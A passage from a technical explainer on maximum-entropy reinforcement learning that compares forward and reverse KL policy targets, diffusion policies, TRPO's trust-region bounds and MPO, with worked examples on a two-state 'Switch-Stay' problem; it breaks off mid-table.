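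With two discrete actions and a softmax policy, Chan and colleagues found no significant difference between the directions. This fits the theory, because such a policy can match the target exactly.

### Experiments with neural networks

The next test was a maze with a misleading exit. The agent received a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for hitting a wall. The nearer exit gave a reward of 1,000 and ended the episode, while the real exit gave 100,000. After 10,000 steps without reaching either exit, the agent returned to the start. The policies were Gaussians produced by neural networks, and each setting had 30 runs of 500,000 steps.

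The researchers counted how often each agent reached the real exit. They concluded that the forward KL explored more and was slightly less sensitive to the temperature. This was their only experiment in which temperatures as high as 10 and 100 worked better than lower ones. Even after two million steps, the successful forward-KL policies were still highly random, so Chan and colleagues suggest lowering the temperature over time.

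The maze experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the KL's direction, because the agents' gradient estimators also differed. The forward-KL agents used weighted importance sampling, while the reverse-KL agents used the gradient of Q. In a version of the maze with discrete actions, the two kinds of agent explored about equally.

Chan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two KL directions on standard benchmarks, which included four continuous-control tasks (Pendulum, Reacher, Swimmer and HalfCheetah) and eight discrete-action tasks, five of them simplified Atari games. The temperature and learning rate mattered more than the direction, and the best combination varied between tasks. They suggest that the targets in these tasks mostly have one peak, which a Gaussian can fit well in either direction, but they did not test this explanation directly.

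### Using both directions

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Soft Actor-Critic*, try to combine the stability of the forward KL with the guarantee of the reverse KL. They start from a convenient fact about Gaussians. If the policy has an independent Gaussian for each action dimension, the forward KL is a constant plus

Σᵢ ( ½ log σᵢ² + E_B[(aᵢ − μᵢ)²]/(2σᵢ²) )

Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the best μᵢ and σᵢ² are the target's mean and variance in dimension i. This rule gives the mean of 0.1 and variance of 0.25 in the two-peaked example above. The agent can therefore calculate the best forward-KL policy without gradient descent if it knows the target's means and variances.

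To estimate them, the critic adds the outputs of a separate network for each action dimension and one more network for interactions between dimensions. The algorithm then needs only one-dimensional integrals. The separate networks give the right means and variances if the dimensions are independent, or if the extra network captures exactly the interactions. But the critic's training loss depends only on the total, so it doesn't force the networks to split the total this way. In a check on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with three action dimensions, the estimated distributions differed somewhat from the true ones but captured their main features.

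The full algorithm minimises the reverse KL plus a penalty of ε times the squared distance between the policy's means and variances and those of the forward fit. In practice, each update continues from the network's current weights, and the forward fit affects the network only through this penalty, although Zhang, Tang and colleagues describe the forward fit as a starting point for each update.

They compared the algorithm with soft actor-critic and other methods on simulated robots, mostly over a million steps, and reported up to 30% more reward per episode. A version that used only the forward fit learned quickly on Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2D but was mediocre or worse on more complex robots, where adding the reverse KL helped. But the forward-only version was the best method on Bipedal Walker, and PPO beat both soft actor-critic and the bidirectional version on Lunar Lander. Since the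 new methods also changed the critic, the comparison with soft actor-critic does not show how much of the difference is due to the KL direction.

The improvement theorem covers an update of this algorithm only if the reverse KL does not rise. A fall in the combined loss does not guarantee this, because the loss can also fall when the policy moves closer to the forward fit. In the two-peaked example, moving from the larger peak to the broad Gaussian raises the reverse KL by 3.2 but reduces the squared distance to the forward fit by 0.22. With ε above about 15, the combined loss would fall even though the move is harmful.

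### Diffusion policies

Another solution is to use a policy that can represent several peaks, such as a diffusion policy. It turns random noise into an action over a series of small steps, each directed by a neural network. Diffusion models can approximate very complicated distributions, but there are two obstacles to using them here. They normally learn from samples of the target, whereas the agent has only a Q-function. Computing the soft Q-function also requires the log-probability of each action, which a diffusion model does not provide directly.

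In *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy*, Dong, Cheng and Zhang (2025) train the network to estimate the noise in a partly noisy action. They draw many possible clean actions around it, weight them by exp(Q/τ) and average the corresponding noise. Like the forward-KL estimator above, this method uses weighted samples and avoids calculating Z. They approximate the log-probability by numerical integration.

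In a toy problem, a point could move to any of four equally good goals. After 6,000 training steps, the diffusion policy had learned to reach all of them, which a single Gaussian would struggle to do. On six simulated robot tasks, with five runs each, the method beat soft actor-critic and two other baselines on four tasks and matched the best of them on the other two. It performed about as well as other diffusion methods. Leaving the entropy of later steps out of the Q-function lowered the returns and made them vary more.

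These scores depend on more than the learned distribution, because at test time the agent draws several actions and takes the one with the highest estimated value. The researchers also chose a separate fixed temperature for each task.

Dong and colleagues cite the convergence theorem for soft policy iteration, but they minimize the error in the predicted noise rather than the reverse KL. They note that the two losses have the same minimum if the policy can represent the target exactly. The improvement theorem therefore applies to an update that reaches the target, but partially reducing the noise error does not guarantee a lower reverse KL.

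Other diffusion methods directly minimise a reverse KL over the whole sequence of steps that produces an action. This KL is an upper bound on the reverse KL between the distributions of final actions, so reducing the first does not always reduce the second. Minimising it also takes a lot of computation, because each gradient has to pass back through every step.

*Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (Thilges, Celik and colleagues, 2026) introduces AMDP, an algorithm that removes most of this overhead. AMDP generates an action, calculates the slope of Q there, and trains the network to push in that direction at randomly chosen points on the path to the action. It can sample these points from a known formula, so it doesn't have to store or repeat the steps that generated the action. The Boltzmann target is the only policy that this procedure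 leaves unchanged.

On a simple simulated task, each round of network updates took 0.99 seconds with either 16 or 128 diffusion steps. The corresponding reverse-KL method took 9.9 seconds with 16 steps and 72 seconds with 128. REPPO, a fast method with a Gaussian policy, took 0.95 seconds.

The researchers tested AMDP on 63 tasks in which it learned from fresh data, with ten runs per task. It outperformed every baseline by a large margin on HumanoidBench, a set of difficult whole-body tasks for simulated humanoids. On the rest of the 63 tasks, the benefit over a Gaussian was smaller. REPPO did about as well on robot manipulation and slightly better on humanoid locomotion, unless AMDP drew 16 actions and took the one with the highest estimated value. On seven further tasks that reused old data, AMDP matched DIME, an earlier diffusion method based on the reverse KL. The methods also differed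 in other ways, so these scores do not show whether the gains came from representing several peaks.

Thilges and colleagues also prove that their procedure converges to the soft-optimal policy, assuming exact action values and a network that can represent the required policy exactly. They replace the entropy, which they cannot calculate, with a lower bound that becomes exact when the policy reaches the target. As with Dong and colleagues' method, the guarantee applies only to completed updates, so a few training steps towards the target may not improve the policy.

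The theory sets no limit on the size of an update, but AMDP needed one in practice when it learned only from fresh data. Thilges and colleagues therefore penalise departures from the old policy's diffusion steps, which does not change the final target. Removing this restriction significantly reduced returns, while making it too tight slowed learning.

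## Why do trust-region methods limit the distance from the old policy?

The exact theory sets no limit on the size of an update, but it assumes exact action values and data from the states that the new policy will visit. A learning agent has neither, and the resulting errors grow as the new policy moves away from the old one. Trust-region methods limit the distance to limit these errors. Halving a small step cuts the error from the missing state data to about a quarter, but only halves the error from inexact action values.

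The classical results don't include an entropy bonus, so until we reach the soft versions, J is the ordinary return and A is the ordinary advantage under the old policy.

### What the surrogate leaves out

Write Ā(s) = Σ π_new(a | s)A(s, a) for the average advantage of the new policy's actions in state s. The true gain and the surrogate are then

J(π_new) − J(π_old) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[Ā(s)], with s drawn from d_new
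L(π_new) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[Ā(s)], with s drawn from d_old

The agent can estimate L from old data by weighting each sampled action by π_new(a | s)/π_old(a | s). Schulman and colleagues note that L and the true gain have the same value and the same gradient when the two policies are the same. The surrogate L therefore gives the right direction for a very small step, but it doesn't show how large the step can be.

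Here is how L performs when the Switch-Stay agent starts in state 0 with the uniform policy:

| New probability of staying in state 0 | New probability of staying in state 1 | Surrogate gain L | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.34 | 1.33 |
| 1 (greedy) | 1 (greedy) | 9.55 | 5.50 |
| 0 (optimal) | 1 (optimal) | 3.50 | 12.50 |

The surrogate L is almost exact near the old policy. But it is 4.05 too high for the greedy policy and far too low for the optimal policy, because it still uses the old policy's state visits, 45% of which are to state 1. An agent that used L to compare policies at any distance from the old one would choose the greedy policy over the optimal one.

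### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford were the first to work out how large a step the surrogate can support. Their conservative policy iteration mixes the old policy with the greedy one:

π_new = (1 − α)π_old + απ′

where π′ is the greedy policy, which has the highest surrogate gain. Schulman and colleagues give a slightly simplified version of the guarantee:

J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ L(π_new) − 2εγ/(1 − γ)² · α²

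Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of π′.

To see where the α² comes from, suppose that at each step the agent independently follows π′ with probability α and the old policy otherwise. Until it first departs from the old policy by following π′, it visits states exactly as the old policy would. The surrogate is accurate for this first departure, because an advantage is the effect of departing once and then returning to the old policy. The surrogate is wrong only when the agent departs again, in a state it might not have reached without the first departure. The probability of departing at two given steps is α².

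In Switch-Stay, the surrogate gain is 9.55α and the penalty is 261α². The difference is largest at α = 0.018. A step of this size raises the probability of staying from 0.5 to 0.509 and guarantees a gain of 0.087.

With this method, the policy after many updates is a mixture of all the greedy policies so far, which is awkward to store when each one is a neural network. Training a single network to imitate the mixture introduces errors that the guarantee doesn't cover. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), neither this method nor its extension, safe policy iteration, has a version for function approximation that keeps the guarantee at each step. But the principle behind both methods doesn't require mixtures. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that one policy's action values predict another policy's performance well if the two visit similar states, as similar policies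 do.

### The TRPO bound in two steps

Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee to any pair of stochastic policies by replacing α with a distance between them. Let α now be the largest total variation between the old and new policies in any state, and let ε be the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. Then

J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ L(π_new) − 4εγ/(1 − γ)² · α²

Their main proof is a version of the coin argument. If both policies choose their actions using the same random numbers, we can make them agree with probability at least 1 − α in every state. The error again comes from two or more disagreements. A second proof, which *FERPO* (Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv, 2026) writes out in detail, makes the two factors of α easier to see.

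The first factor comes from the visits. A policy's visitation distribution satisfies

d = (1 − γ)ρ₀ + γdP

where ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states and P contains the probabilities of moving between states under that policy. The first term is the initial visit and the second is every later one. Subtracting the equation for the old policy from the one for the new policy removes ρ₀ and leaves

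d_new − d_old = γ(d_new − d_old)P_new + γd_old(P_new − P_old)

Now add up the absolute values over all states. Moving both distributions forward with the same P_new cannot increase the difference between them, so the first term contributes at most γ times the total on the left. In the second term, the two policies' action probabilities differ by at most 2α in total in each state, so the probabilities of the next state do too. Hence

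Σ |d_new(s) − d_old(s)| ≤ 2γα/(1 − γ)

The second factor comes from the advantages. The old policy's advantages average to zero under the old policy, so we can subtract that average from Ā without changing it:

Ā(s) = Σ (π_new(a | s) − π_old(a | s))A(s, a)

The new policy's average advantage in every state is at most 2αε in absolute value, so it is close to zero when the new policy hardly differs from the old one.

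The surrogate's error is 1/(1 − γ) times the change in visits, weighted by Ā. Multiplying the two limits gives

1/(1 − γ) × 2γα/(1 − γ) × 2αε = 4εγα²/(1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) converts averages into discounted totals. The other accounts for how a single different action can change every later state.

### Is the constant 4 or 2?

Some later papers print 2 in place of 4. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this while using the same definitions as Schulman and colleagues. Both papers use the largest absolute advantage and define total variation as half the sum of absolute differences. With these definitions, 2 is too small, as a two-state counterexample shows.

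The agent starts in a state called "home". Under the old policy, it always stays there and is equally likely to take a good action, with an advantage of 1, or a bad action, with an advantage of −1. A third action, which the old policy never takes, also has an advantage of 1 but moves the agent permanently to a state called "away". There, the old policy is again equally likely to take a good action or a bad one, with advantages of 1 and −1. We can always choose rewards that produce these advantages. The new policy shifts a probability of 0.01 from the bad action to the third action at home, and from the good action to the bad action in the away state.

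With γ = 0.9, the surrogate gain is 0.200, because the surrogate leaves out the away state. The actual gain is 0.167. The error of 0.033 is just within the limit of 0.036 given by the constant 4, but nearly twice the limit of 0.018 given by the constant 2. As the policy change shrinks, the error approaches the limit for the constant 4, so no smaller constant works in general.

Several similar formulas correctly use the constant 2. The constant is 2 in conservative policy iteration because a mixture's average advantage is exactly α times that of π′, so the second step gives αε instead of 2αε, where ε is defined as an average. It is also 2 when the penalty uses the KL divergence instead of the squared total variation.

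### From total variation to KL divergence

The KL divergence is easier to calculate for Gaussians and other common policies. Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV² ≤ ½KL

Pinsker's inequality, TV² ≤ KL/2, holds with the two policies in either order because total variation is symmetric. With it, the penalty becomes 2εγ/(1 − γ)² times the largest KL divergence in any state. Schulman and colleagues use the weaker inequality TV² ≤ KL, which leaves the constant at 4 and doubles the penalty. For small changes from the uniform policy in Switch-Stay, the KL divergence is almost exactly 2TV², so Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact, while the weaker one halves both the best step and its guaranteed gain.

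### The largest gain the bound can guarantee

The lower bound on the change in return is zero when the new policy is the same as the old one, so the highest lower bound is at least zero. If the agent chooses the policy with that bound, the true return cannot fall. Schulman and colleagues prove that the return never decreases when the agent repeats this step, if it knows the advantages exactly. Optimisation researchers call this procedure minorisation-maximisation, because each round maximises a function that lies below the true objective and touches it at the current point.

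The guaranteed steps are tiny. In Switch-Stay the largest absolute advantage is 1.45, so the penalty is

4 × 1.45 × 0.9/0.1² × TV² = 522 TV²

If the probability of staying rises by x in both states, the surrogate gain is 19.1x. Equal changes are best because the penalty depends only on the larger change. The lower bound, 19.1x − 522x², is highest at x = 0.018. This step raises each probability from 0.50 to about 0.518 and guarantees a gain of 0.17.

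The surrogate's prediction was within 0.0006 of the actual gain of 0.35, while the bound allowed for an error of 0.17. Most of the difference between these two errors comes from the limit on how much the share of visits to each state can change. The first step of the proof allows the share for state 1 to change by up to 0.165, but it changes by only 0.0017. The limit is meant for problems like the home-and-away example, where one different action can take the agent somewhere it never leaves. In Switch-Stay, the agent soon returns to either state, and staying longer in both leaves its share of time in each almost unchanged.

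A full greedy step gains 5.50, but its penalty is 130.5, so the bound only guarantees that the return will not fall by more than 121. The bound gives a sufficient condition for improvement, not a necessary one, so a step that fails it may still improve the policy.

Longer horizons make the guaranteed steps even smaller. With γ = 0.99, the penalty in Switch-Stay is about 59,200 TV². The step with the largest guaranteed gain moves each probability only from 0.5 to 0.5017. That gain is still 0.17, although the optimal policy is now 147.5 better than the uniform one.

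### How TRPO replaces the penalty with a constraint

Schulman and colleagues knew that the theoretical penalty would make the steps too small to be useful. They also found it hard to choose a smaller penalty weight that worked reliably. TRPO therefore drops the penalty and solves

maximise L(π_new) subject to E[KL(π_old‖π_new)] ≤ δ, with s drawn from d_old

"Trust Region Policy Optimization" sets the limit δ to 0.01 in all its robot experiments. The algorithm finds a direction by treating the surrogate L as linear and the KL divergence as quadratic. It takes the longest step that the constraint allows under these approximations, then shortens it until the surrogate improves and the actual divergence is within the limit. The paper reports that without this last check, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

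Using the constraint loses the guarantee in two ways. First, δ is fixed regardless of ε and γ. In Switch-Stay with γ = 0.9, TRPO's best step with δ = 0.01 moves the probability of staying to about 0.538 in state 0 and 0.596 in state 1. The surrogate gain is 1.48 and the actual gain is 1.53, but the theoretical penalty is 4.8. The step improves the policy, but it is far larger than any step for which the bound guarantees improvement.

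Second, the constraint limits the average KL divergence over the states that the old policy visits, while the bound uses the largest divergence in any state. In the step just described, the divergence in state 1 is nearly twice δ. A state that receives 1% of the old policy's visits could have a divergence of 1, and the constraint doesn't limit the divergence in states that the old policy never visits. Schulman and colleagues chose the average because a separate constraint for every state would be impractical.

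The two-step proof shows how much a constraint on the average total variation can still guarantee. Bounding the change in visits requires only the average over the old policy's states, because the term γd_old(P_new − P_old) already weights each state by the old policy's visits. Bounding the average advantage requires more, because Ā must also be small in states that the new policy may reach but the old one rarely or never visited. An average constraint doesn't ensure this, so one factor of α remains but the other may be as large as 1. In the home-and-away example, an average constraint would limit how often the agent leaves home but not what it does afterwards.

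Even the remaining factor is of little use at long horizons. An average KL divergence of 0.01 allows an average total variation of up to 0.07. At γ = 0.99, the value in Schulman and colleagues' robot experiments, the limit on the total variation between the two visitation distributions is then 7. Total variation can never exceed 1, so the theory doesn't restrict how much TRPO's steps can change the visitation distribution.

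The case for the constraint is mainly experimental. Schulman and colleagues could limit the distance in every state only on the cart-pole balancing task, where this version learned somewhat more slowly than the one that limits the average distance but behaved similarly. They also compared TRPO with the natural policy gradient, which uses the same update direction but a fixed penalty weight. With the best of several step sizes, the natural gradient did well on the two easier tasks but never learned to make the simulated hopper or walker move forward. TRPO solved all the tasks. These results, each averaged over five runs, suggest that a fixed distance is easier to tune than a fixed penalty, but they don't show that the distance was safe in every state.

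### Bounds for the soft return

For the soft return, Ā(s) uses the soft advantages, and the one-step gain G(s) also includes the correction −τ KL(π_new‖π_old). The soft surrogate averages G over the old policy's states instead of the new policy's. Sanokowski and colleagues prove that

J_τ(π_new) − J_τ(π_old) ≥ L_τ(π_new) − 4εγ/(1 − γ)² · max TV² − τ/(1 − γ) · max KL(π_new‖π_old)

where J_τ is the soft return, L_τ is the soft surrogate, ε is the largest absolute soft advantage, and both maxima are over states. The squared term comes from the same two steps as before. The last term allows for the fact that the KL part of G also changes when the agent visits different states. Its average over any set of visits lies between zero and its maximum, so changing the visits can cost at most that maximum.

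In this inequality, the surrogate measures how much closer the policy has moved to the Boltzmann target, and the two penalties measure how far it has moved from the old policy.

In Switch-Stay at τ = 1, the step with the largest gain guaranteed by this bound moves each probability to 0.517 and gains at least 0.16. A full step to the target would gain 5.47, and the soft improvement theorem guarantees that it does not make the policy worse, but the bound's squared penalty for that step is about 105, far more than the gain. The trust-region bound is therefore much weaker than the improvement theorem when the divergence from the target falls in every state and the action values are exact. It is useful when an update raises the divergence in some states and lowers it in others, as can happen with a neural network whose weights affect every state.

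The bound also assumes that the soft advantages are limited in size. This assumption can fail because a soft advantage includes −τ log π_old(a | s), so an action that the old policy takes once in a million times has 13.8τ added to its advantage. For a Gaussian passed through a tanh function, the probability density falls to zero at the ends of the action range, and this term grows without limit. Such policies are common in continuous control, and Sanokowski and colleagues use them. For these policies, ε is infinite and the bound, as stated, provides no guarantee.

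The order of the policies in the KL divergence matters too, because TRPO limits KL(π_old‖π_new) and the last penalty uses KL(π_new‖π_old). Sanokowski and colleagues show that, for Gaussian policies, a limit of δ on one divergence implies a limit of δe^(1 + 2δ) on the other. If δ = 0.01 in every state, the second divergence is at most 0.028 in each. A limit on the average over states does not guarantee this bound in each state.

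### Why a first-order penalty is a problem

Chan and colleagues had earlier proved a soft bound with a different penalty. If KL(π_new‖π_old) is at most κ in every state, their Proposition 11 gives

J_τ(π_new) − J_τ(π_old) ≥ L_τ(π_new) − 4√2/(1 − γ) · V_max√κ

where V_max is the largest soft value. (They also write the bound in terms of the fall in divergence from the target, but the second line of their equation omits the factor τ in front of it. Their next proposition includes it.)

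The square root makes a large difference because it causes the penalty to shrink by the same factor as the surrogate gain when the step is reduced. For small changes, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the total variation, so its square root is roughly proportional to the total variation, as is the surrogate gain. If the penalty is larger than the gain for one small step, it is therefore larger for all of them.

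In Switch-Stay, for example, if the probability of staying rises by a small x in both states, the surrogate gain is about 19.1x. V_max is at least 12.43, the uniform policy's soft value in state 1, so the penalty is at least 994x, which is more than 50 times the gain however small x is.

By Pinsker's inequality, the average soft advantage in a state is at most √2 ε√κ, while the penalty contains 4√2 V_max√κ. In almost any problem, the right-hand side is therefore negative for every new policy. The exception is a problem where some soft advantage is more than four times V_max. Ordinary differences in value cannot be that large, so this would take an action that the old policy almost never chooses. A smaller κ usually does not help, because both expressions scale with √κ, although Chan and colleagues remark that κ must be rather small when V_max is large.

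A second-order penalty avoids this. Suppose the old policy differs from its target in some state that it visits, and every action has a positive probability. If the agent follows the target with a small probability C and the old policy otherwise, the surrogate gain is at least proportional to C. Both penalties in Sanokowski and colleagues' bound are proportional to C² when C is small. With finitely many actions, the gain therefore exceeds the penalties when C is small enough. The two-step proof is worth the effort because using only one of the steps leaves a single factor of total variation, and the resulting bound may not guarantee an improvement for any update.

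### What errors in the action values do

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the old policy's action values exactly. TRPO's theory also leaves out errors in the advantages, though Schulman and colleagues say that Kakade and Langford's treatment of these errors would apply to it too. Chan and colleagues include such errors in the exact soft identity.

Suppose the critic's estimate is Q̂(s, a) = Q_old(s, a) + e(s, a), and the agent builds its target B̂ from Q̂. Then

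J_τ(π_new) − J_τ(π_old) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ τ KL(π_old‖B̂) − τ KL(π_new‖B̂) − Σ (π_new(a | s) − π_old(a | s))e(s, a) ], with s drawn from d_new

The first two terms are the agent's estimate of the improvement. The last term is the part of that estimate due only to the critic's error. The soft return rises exactly when the average estimated improvement is larger than the average of this error term. Chan and colleagues' Lemma 9 and Corollary 10 omit the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the error term, which makes it ten times too small at γ = 0.9. Their Proposition 12, which combines the errors with the trust-region penalty, places the factor correctly.

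The size of an error matters less than how it differs between actions. If the critic overestimates every action in a state by 100, the error term is zero, because the changes in probability add up to zero. Overestimating one action does more harm the more the new policy increases that action's probability. Moving towards B̂ tends to cause such increases, since it shifts probability towards actions with high estimates, including those that are high by mistake.

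Take state 0 of Switch-Stay at τ = 1, where staying is worth 1.10 more than switching under the uniform policy. Suppose the critic overestimates staying by 2, so the estimated difference is 3.10. The target policy then stays with probability 0.957 instead of 0.750. A full step to it appears to gain 0.901 per visit, but the critic's error inflates that figure by 0.914, so the true gain is −0.013. With exact values, a full step would gain 0.144.

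A smaller step avoids this loss. If the agent raises the probability of staying to only 0.6, the true gain is 0.090 per visit. The critic's estimates ranked the actions correctly, and only the size of the difference was wrong, so limiting the distance from the old policy keeps the agent from moving too far in a good direction.

If the critic instead underestimates staying by 2, switching appears better by 0.90. Every step towards the target now lowers the one-step value. The error term is at most 2TV times the largest error, so it falls in proportion to the step, as the estimated gain does. By keeping the step small, a trust region can limit the loss from such an error, but it cannot turn the update into an improvement. To improve the policy, the agent needs a more accurate critic, particularly for the actions that the new policy will take more often, in the states where it will take them.

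## How do MPO and related methods combine the two distances?

An agent can move towards the Boltzmann target and stay close to its old policy in the same update by maximising the one-step soft value minus a penalty, λ KL(π_new‖π_old), for moving away from the old policy. With exact action values the penalty only slows learning, so every reason to use it comes from errors and limited samples.

### The combined target

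In state s, the agent now chooses π to maximise

Σ π(a)(Q_old(s, a) − τ log π(a)) − λ KL(π‖π_old)

Writing out the KL divergence and collecting the log π terms gives

Σ π(a)(Q_old(s, a) + λ log π_old(a | s) − (τ + λ) log π(a))

This is the original soft problem with temperature τ + λ, and with λ log π_old added to the action values. The solution is therefore a Boltzmann distribution again:

B_λ(a | s) = π_old(a | s)^(λ/(τ+λ)) exp(Q_old(s, a)/(τ + λ)) / Z_λ(s)

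Sanokowski and colleagues derive the same formula for their algorithm, FERPO. Setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary target B and soft policy iteration. Setting τ = 0 gives π_old exp(Q/λ)/Z, which reweights the old policy's actions exponentially by value, as MPO does.

With two actions, the log-odds of B_λ are a weighted average of the old policy's log-odds, with weight λ/(τ + λ), and B's log-odds, with weight τ/(τ + λ). In state 0 of Switch-Stay, the uniform policy has log-odds of 0, and B has log-odds of 1.10 at τ = 1. With λ = 1, both weights are 1/2, so the new log-odds are 0.55 and the agent stays with probability 0.634, compared with 0.750 under B.

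The penalty also makes the target easier to estimate from samples. If the agent draws candidate actions from the old policy, it has to weight each one by B_λ/π_old, which is proportional to (B/π_old)^(τ/(τ+λ)). If one action's weight would be 1,000 times another's without the penalty, it is only 5.6 times as large with λ = 3τ, so a single sample is less likely to dominate the update.

### What the exact update gains

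If the agent adopts B_λ exactly, its one-step soft value rises by

F(π_new) − V_old = (τ + λ) KL(π_old‖π_new) + λ KL(π_new‖π_old)

To prove this, apply the one-step identity at temperature τ + λ. For any π,

F(π) − λ KL(π‖π_old) = (τ + λ) log Z_λ − (τ + λ) KL(π‖B_λ)

The penalty is zero at π = π_old, so V_old = (τ + λ) log Z_λ − (τ + λ) KL(π_old‖π_new). At π = π_new, the last divergence is zero, so F(π_new) = (τ + λ) log Z_λ + λ KL(π_new‖π_old). Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the formula.

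In state 0 of Switch-Stay, starting from the uniform policy at τ = 1, the numbers are:

| λ | New probability of staying | KL(π_new‖π_old) | One-step gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.131 | 0.144 |
| 1 | 0.634 | 0.036 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.568 | 0.009 | 0.066 |
| 9 | 0.527 | 0.002 | 0.029 |

At λ = 1 the agent keeps 77% of the gain with only 28% of the KL divergence from the old policy. The last part of the move to the target adds little gain for the distance it covers, because the soft value is flat near its maximum.

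Both terms of the gain are non-negative in every state, so the improvement theorem applies to the exact update at any λ. The change in soft return is 1/(1 − γ) times the average gain over the new policy's state visits.

The penalty does more good than harm when the critic is wrong. In the earlier example, a critic overestimated the value of staying in state 0 by 2, and a full step to the resulting target lost 0.013 per visit. With λ = 1 and the same faulty critic, the agent stays with probability 0.825 and gains 0.128.

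### λ changes the speed, τ changes the result

Suppose an update leaves the policy unchanged and every action has a positive probability. Then π_old is proportional to π_old^(λ/(τ+λ)) exp(Q/(τ+λ)), and solving for π_old shows that it is proportional to exp(Q/τ). The policy therefore matches its own Boltzmann target, so it is soft-optimal. This condition depends on τ but not on λ.

The soft value of state 0 in Switch-Stay shows the effect when the agent evaluates each new policy exactly, at τ = 1:

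| Updates | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.43 | 11.43 | 11.43 |
| 1 | 16.90 | 15.73 | 13.96 |
| 2 | 17.73 | 17.29 | 15.62 |
| 3 | 17.76 | 17.67 | 16.65 |
| 4 | 17.76 | 17.74 | 17.22 |
| Limit | 17.76 | 17.76 | 17.76 |

The penalty also damps the swings. Without it, the probability of staying in state 0 jumps to 0.750 before falling below its limit. With λ = 1, the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.634, 0.596, 0.532 and 0.496, and approaches the limit of 0.460 from above.

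For a critic that never changes, Sanokowski and colleagues give the policy after n updates in closed form. Writing β = λ/(τ + λ), it is proportional to

π₀(a)^(βⁿ) exp((1 − βⁿ)Q(a)/τ)

Each update multiplies the influence of the initial policy π₀ by β, and multiplies the forward KL from B to the policy by at most β. Full reinforcement learning, where the agent re-estimates Q after each update, needs a separate convergence argument.

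### MPO: evaluating the policy

Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, arrive at the τ = 0 update by treating control as statistical inference. They imagine observing that the agent succeeded, with the probability of success proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and ask which actions it probably took. Expectation maximisation (EM), a standard method for such problems, alternates between two steps. The E-step finds an improved action distribution q while the policy stays fixed, and the M-step fits the policy to q. The objective that both steps should increase is

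J(q, π) = E_q[ Σ γᵗ (r − α KL(q‖π)) ]

plus the log of a prior over the policy's parameters. Here α weights the penalty, as λ does above.

Before the E-step, MPO evaluates the current policy. Since q starts equal to π, the penalty is zero and the critic can learn the ordinary action values, with no entropy or KL terms. It learns them from a replay buffer of past experience using Retrace, which corrects multi-step returns to account for older policies having chosen the actions.

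As in policy iteration, the E-step then chooses the best action distribution for one step only. Abdolmaleki and colleagues call this a partial E-step, because a full E-step would use q for the later steps too.

### MPO: the constrained E-step

A fixed α is hard to choose because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. MPO therefore sets a budget ε for the divergence and solves

maximise E[ Σ q(a | s)Q(s, a) ] subject to E[ KL(q‖π_old) ] ≤ ε

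with states drawn from the replay buffer. The solution is

q(a | s) = π_old(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/η) / Z(s)

where η is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. To find η, the agent minimises the dual function

g(η) = ηε + η E[ log Σ π_old(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/η) ]

This function is convex, and its slope is ε − E[KL(q‖π_old)]. So a gradient step lowers η when the expected KL is below ε and raises η when it is above ε.

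For the uniform policy in Switch-Stay, with states weighted by its visits from state 0 and ε = 0.1, the minimum is at η = 2.16. The resulting q stays with probability 0.62 in state 0 and 0.79 in state 1, and the divergence is 0.03 in state 0 and 0.18 in state 1. Because ε limits the average divergence across states, MPO can put most of it in state 1, where the gap in value is larger. As with automatic temperature tuning, rescaling the rewards changes η but not q.

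The parameter η behaves like λ, although Abdolmaleki and colleagues call η a temperature. A high η keeps q near the old policy, which a high τ does not. After k exact updates, the policy is proportional to the initial policy times exp(Q₁/η₁ + … + Q_k/η_k). Because no term maintains the entropy, the policy keeps sharpening and moves towards the ordinary optimum rather than a soft one.

In practice, MPO needs only samples. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. The algorithm draws a batch of states from the buffer and samples several actions from the old policy in each state. It then evaluates each action's value, Q, and gives the action a weight proportional to exp(Q/η), normalised within its state. The weights don't include the factor π_old because the actions already come from that policy. Unlike soft actor-critic,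 this procedure doesn't need the gradient of Q with respect to the action.

### MPO: fitting the policy

The weights define q only at the sampled actions in the sampled states. The M-step extends it to the rest by training the policy network to maximise

E[ Σ q(a | s) log π_new(a | s) ] subject to E[ KL(π_old‖π_new) ] ≤ ε′

The first part is weighted maximum likelihood, an ordinary supervised learning problem. The constraint comes from the prior, a Gaussian centred on the current parameters. Finding the most probable parameters given a prior is called maximum a posteriori estimation, which gives the algorithm its name.

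Even when q is close to the old policy, a network fitted to a few samples can still change a great deal elsewhere. A tighter budget in the E-step would limit only the weights on the sampled actions, so a second constraint limits how far the network itself can change, including at actions that the agent did not sample.

The variance of a Gaussian policy can also shrink too soon. Suppose the old policy is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the action value is −½(a − 5)², and η = 4. Then q is a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 0.8. Fitting q exactly makes the policy narrower even though the best action is still four units from the new mean, and after many such updates the policy can stop exploring too early.

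Abdolmaleki and colleagues fit the mean and the covariance separately, holding the other at its old value each time. In the example, the variance is fitted as the spread of q around the old mean of 0, which gives 0.8 + 1² = 1.8. So the policy widens while its mean moves towards the optimum and narrows once the mean reaches it, without an entropy bonus. Separate fits also allow separate budgets, and the original MPO experiments already used 0.1 for the mean and 0.0001 for the covariance.

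### Which way round are the KL divergences?

MPO contains three KL divergences, and only one of them measures the distance to a target.

| Divergence | Use in MPO | Same order elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| KL(q‖π_old) | Limit in the E-step | The penalty with weight λ above |
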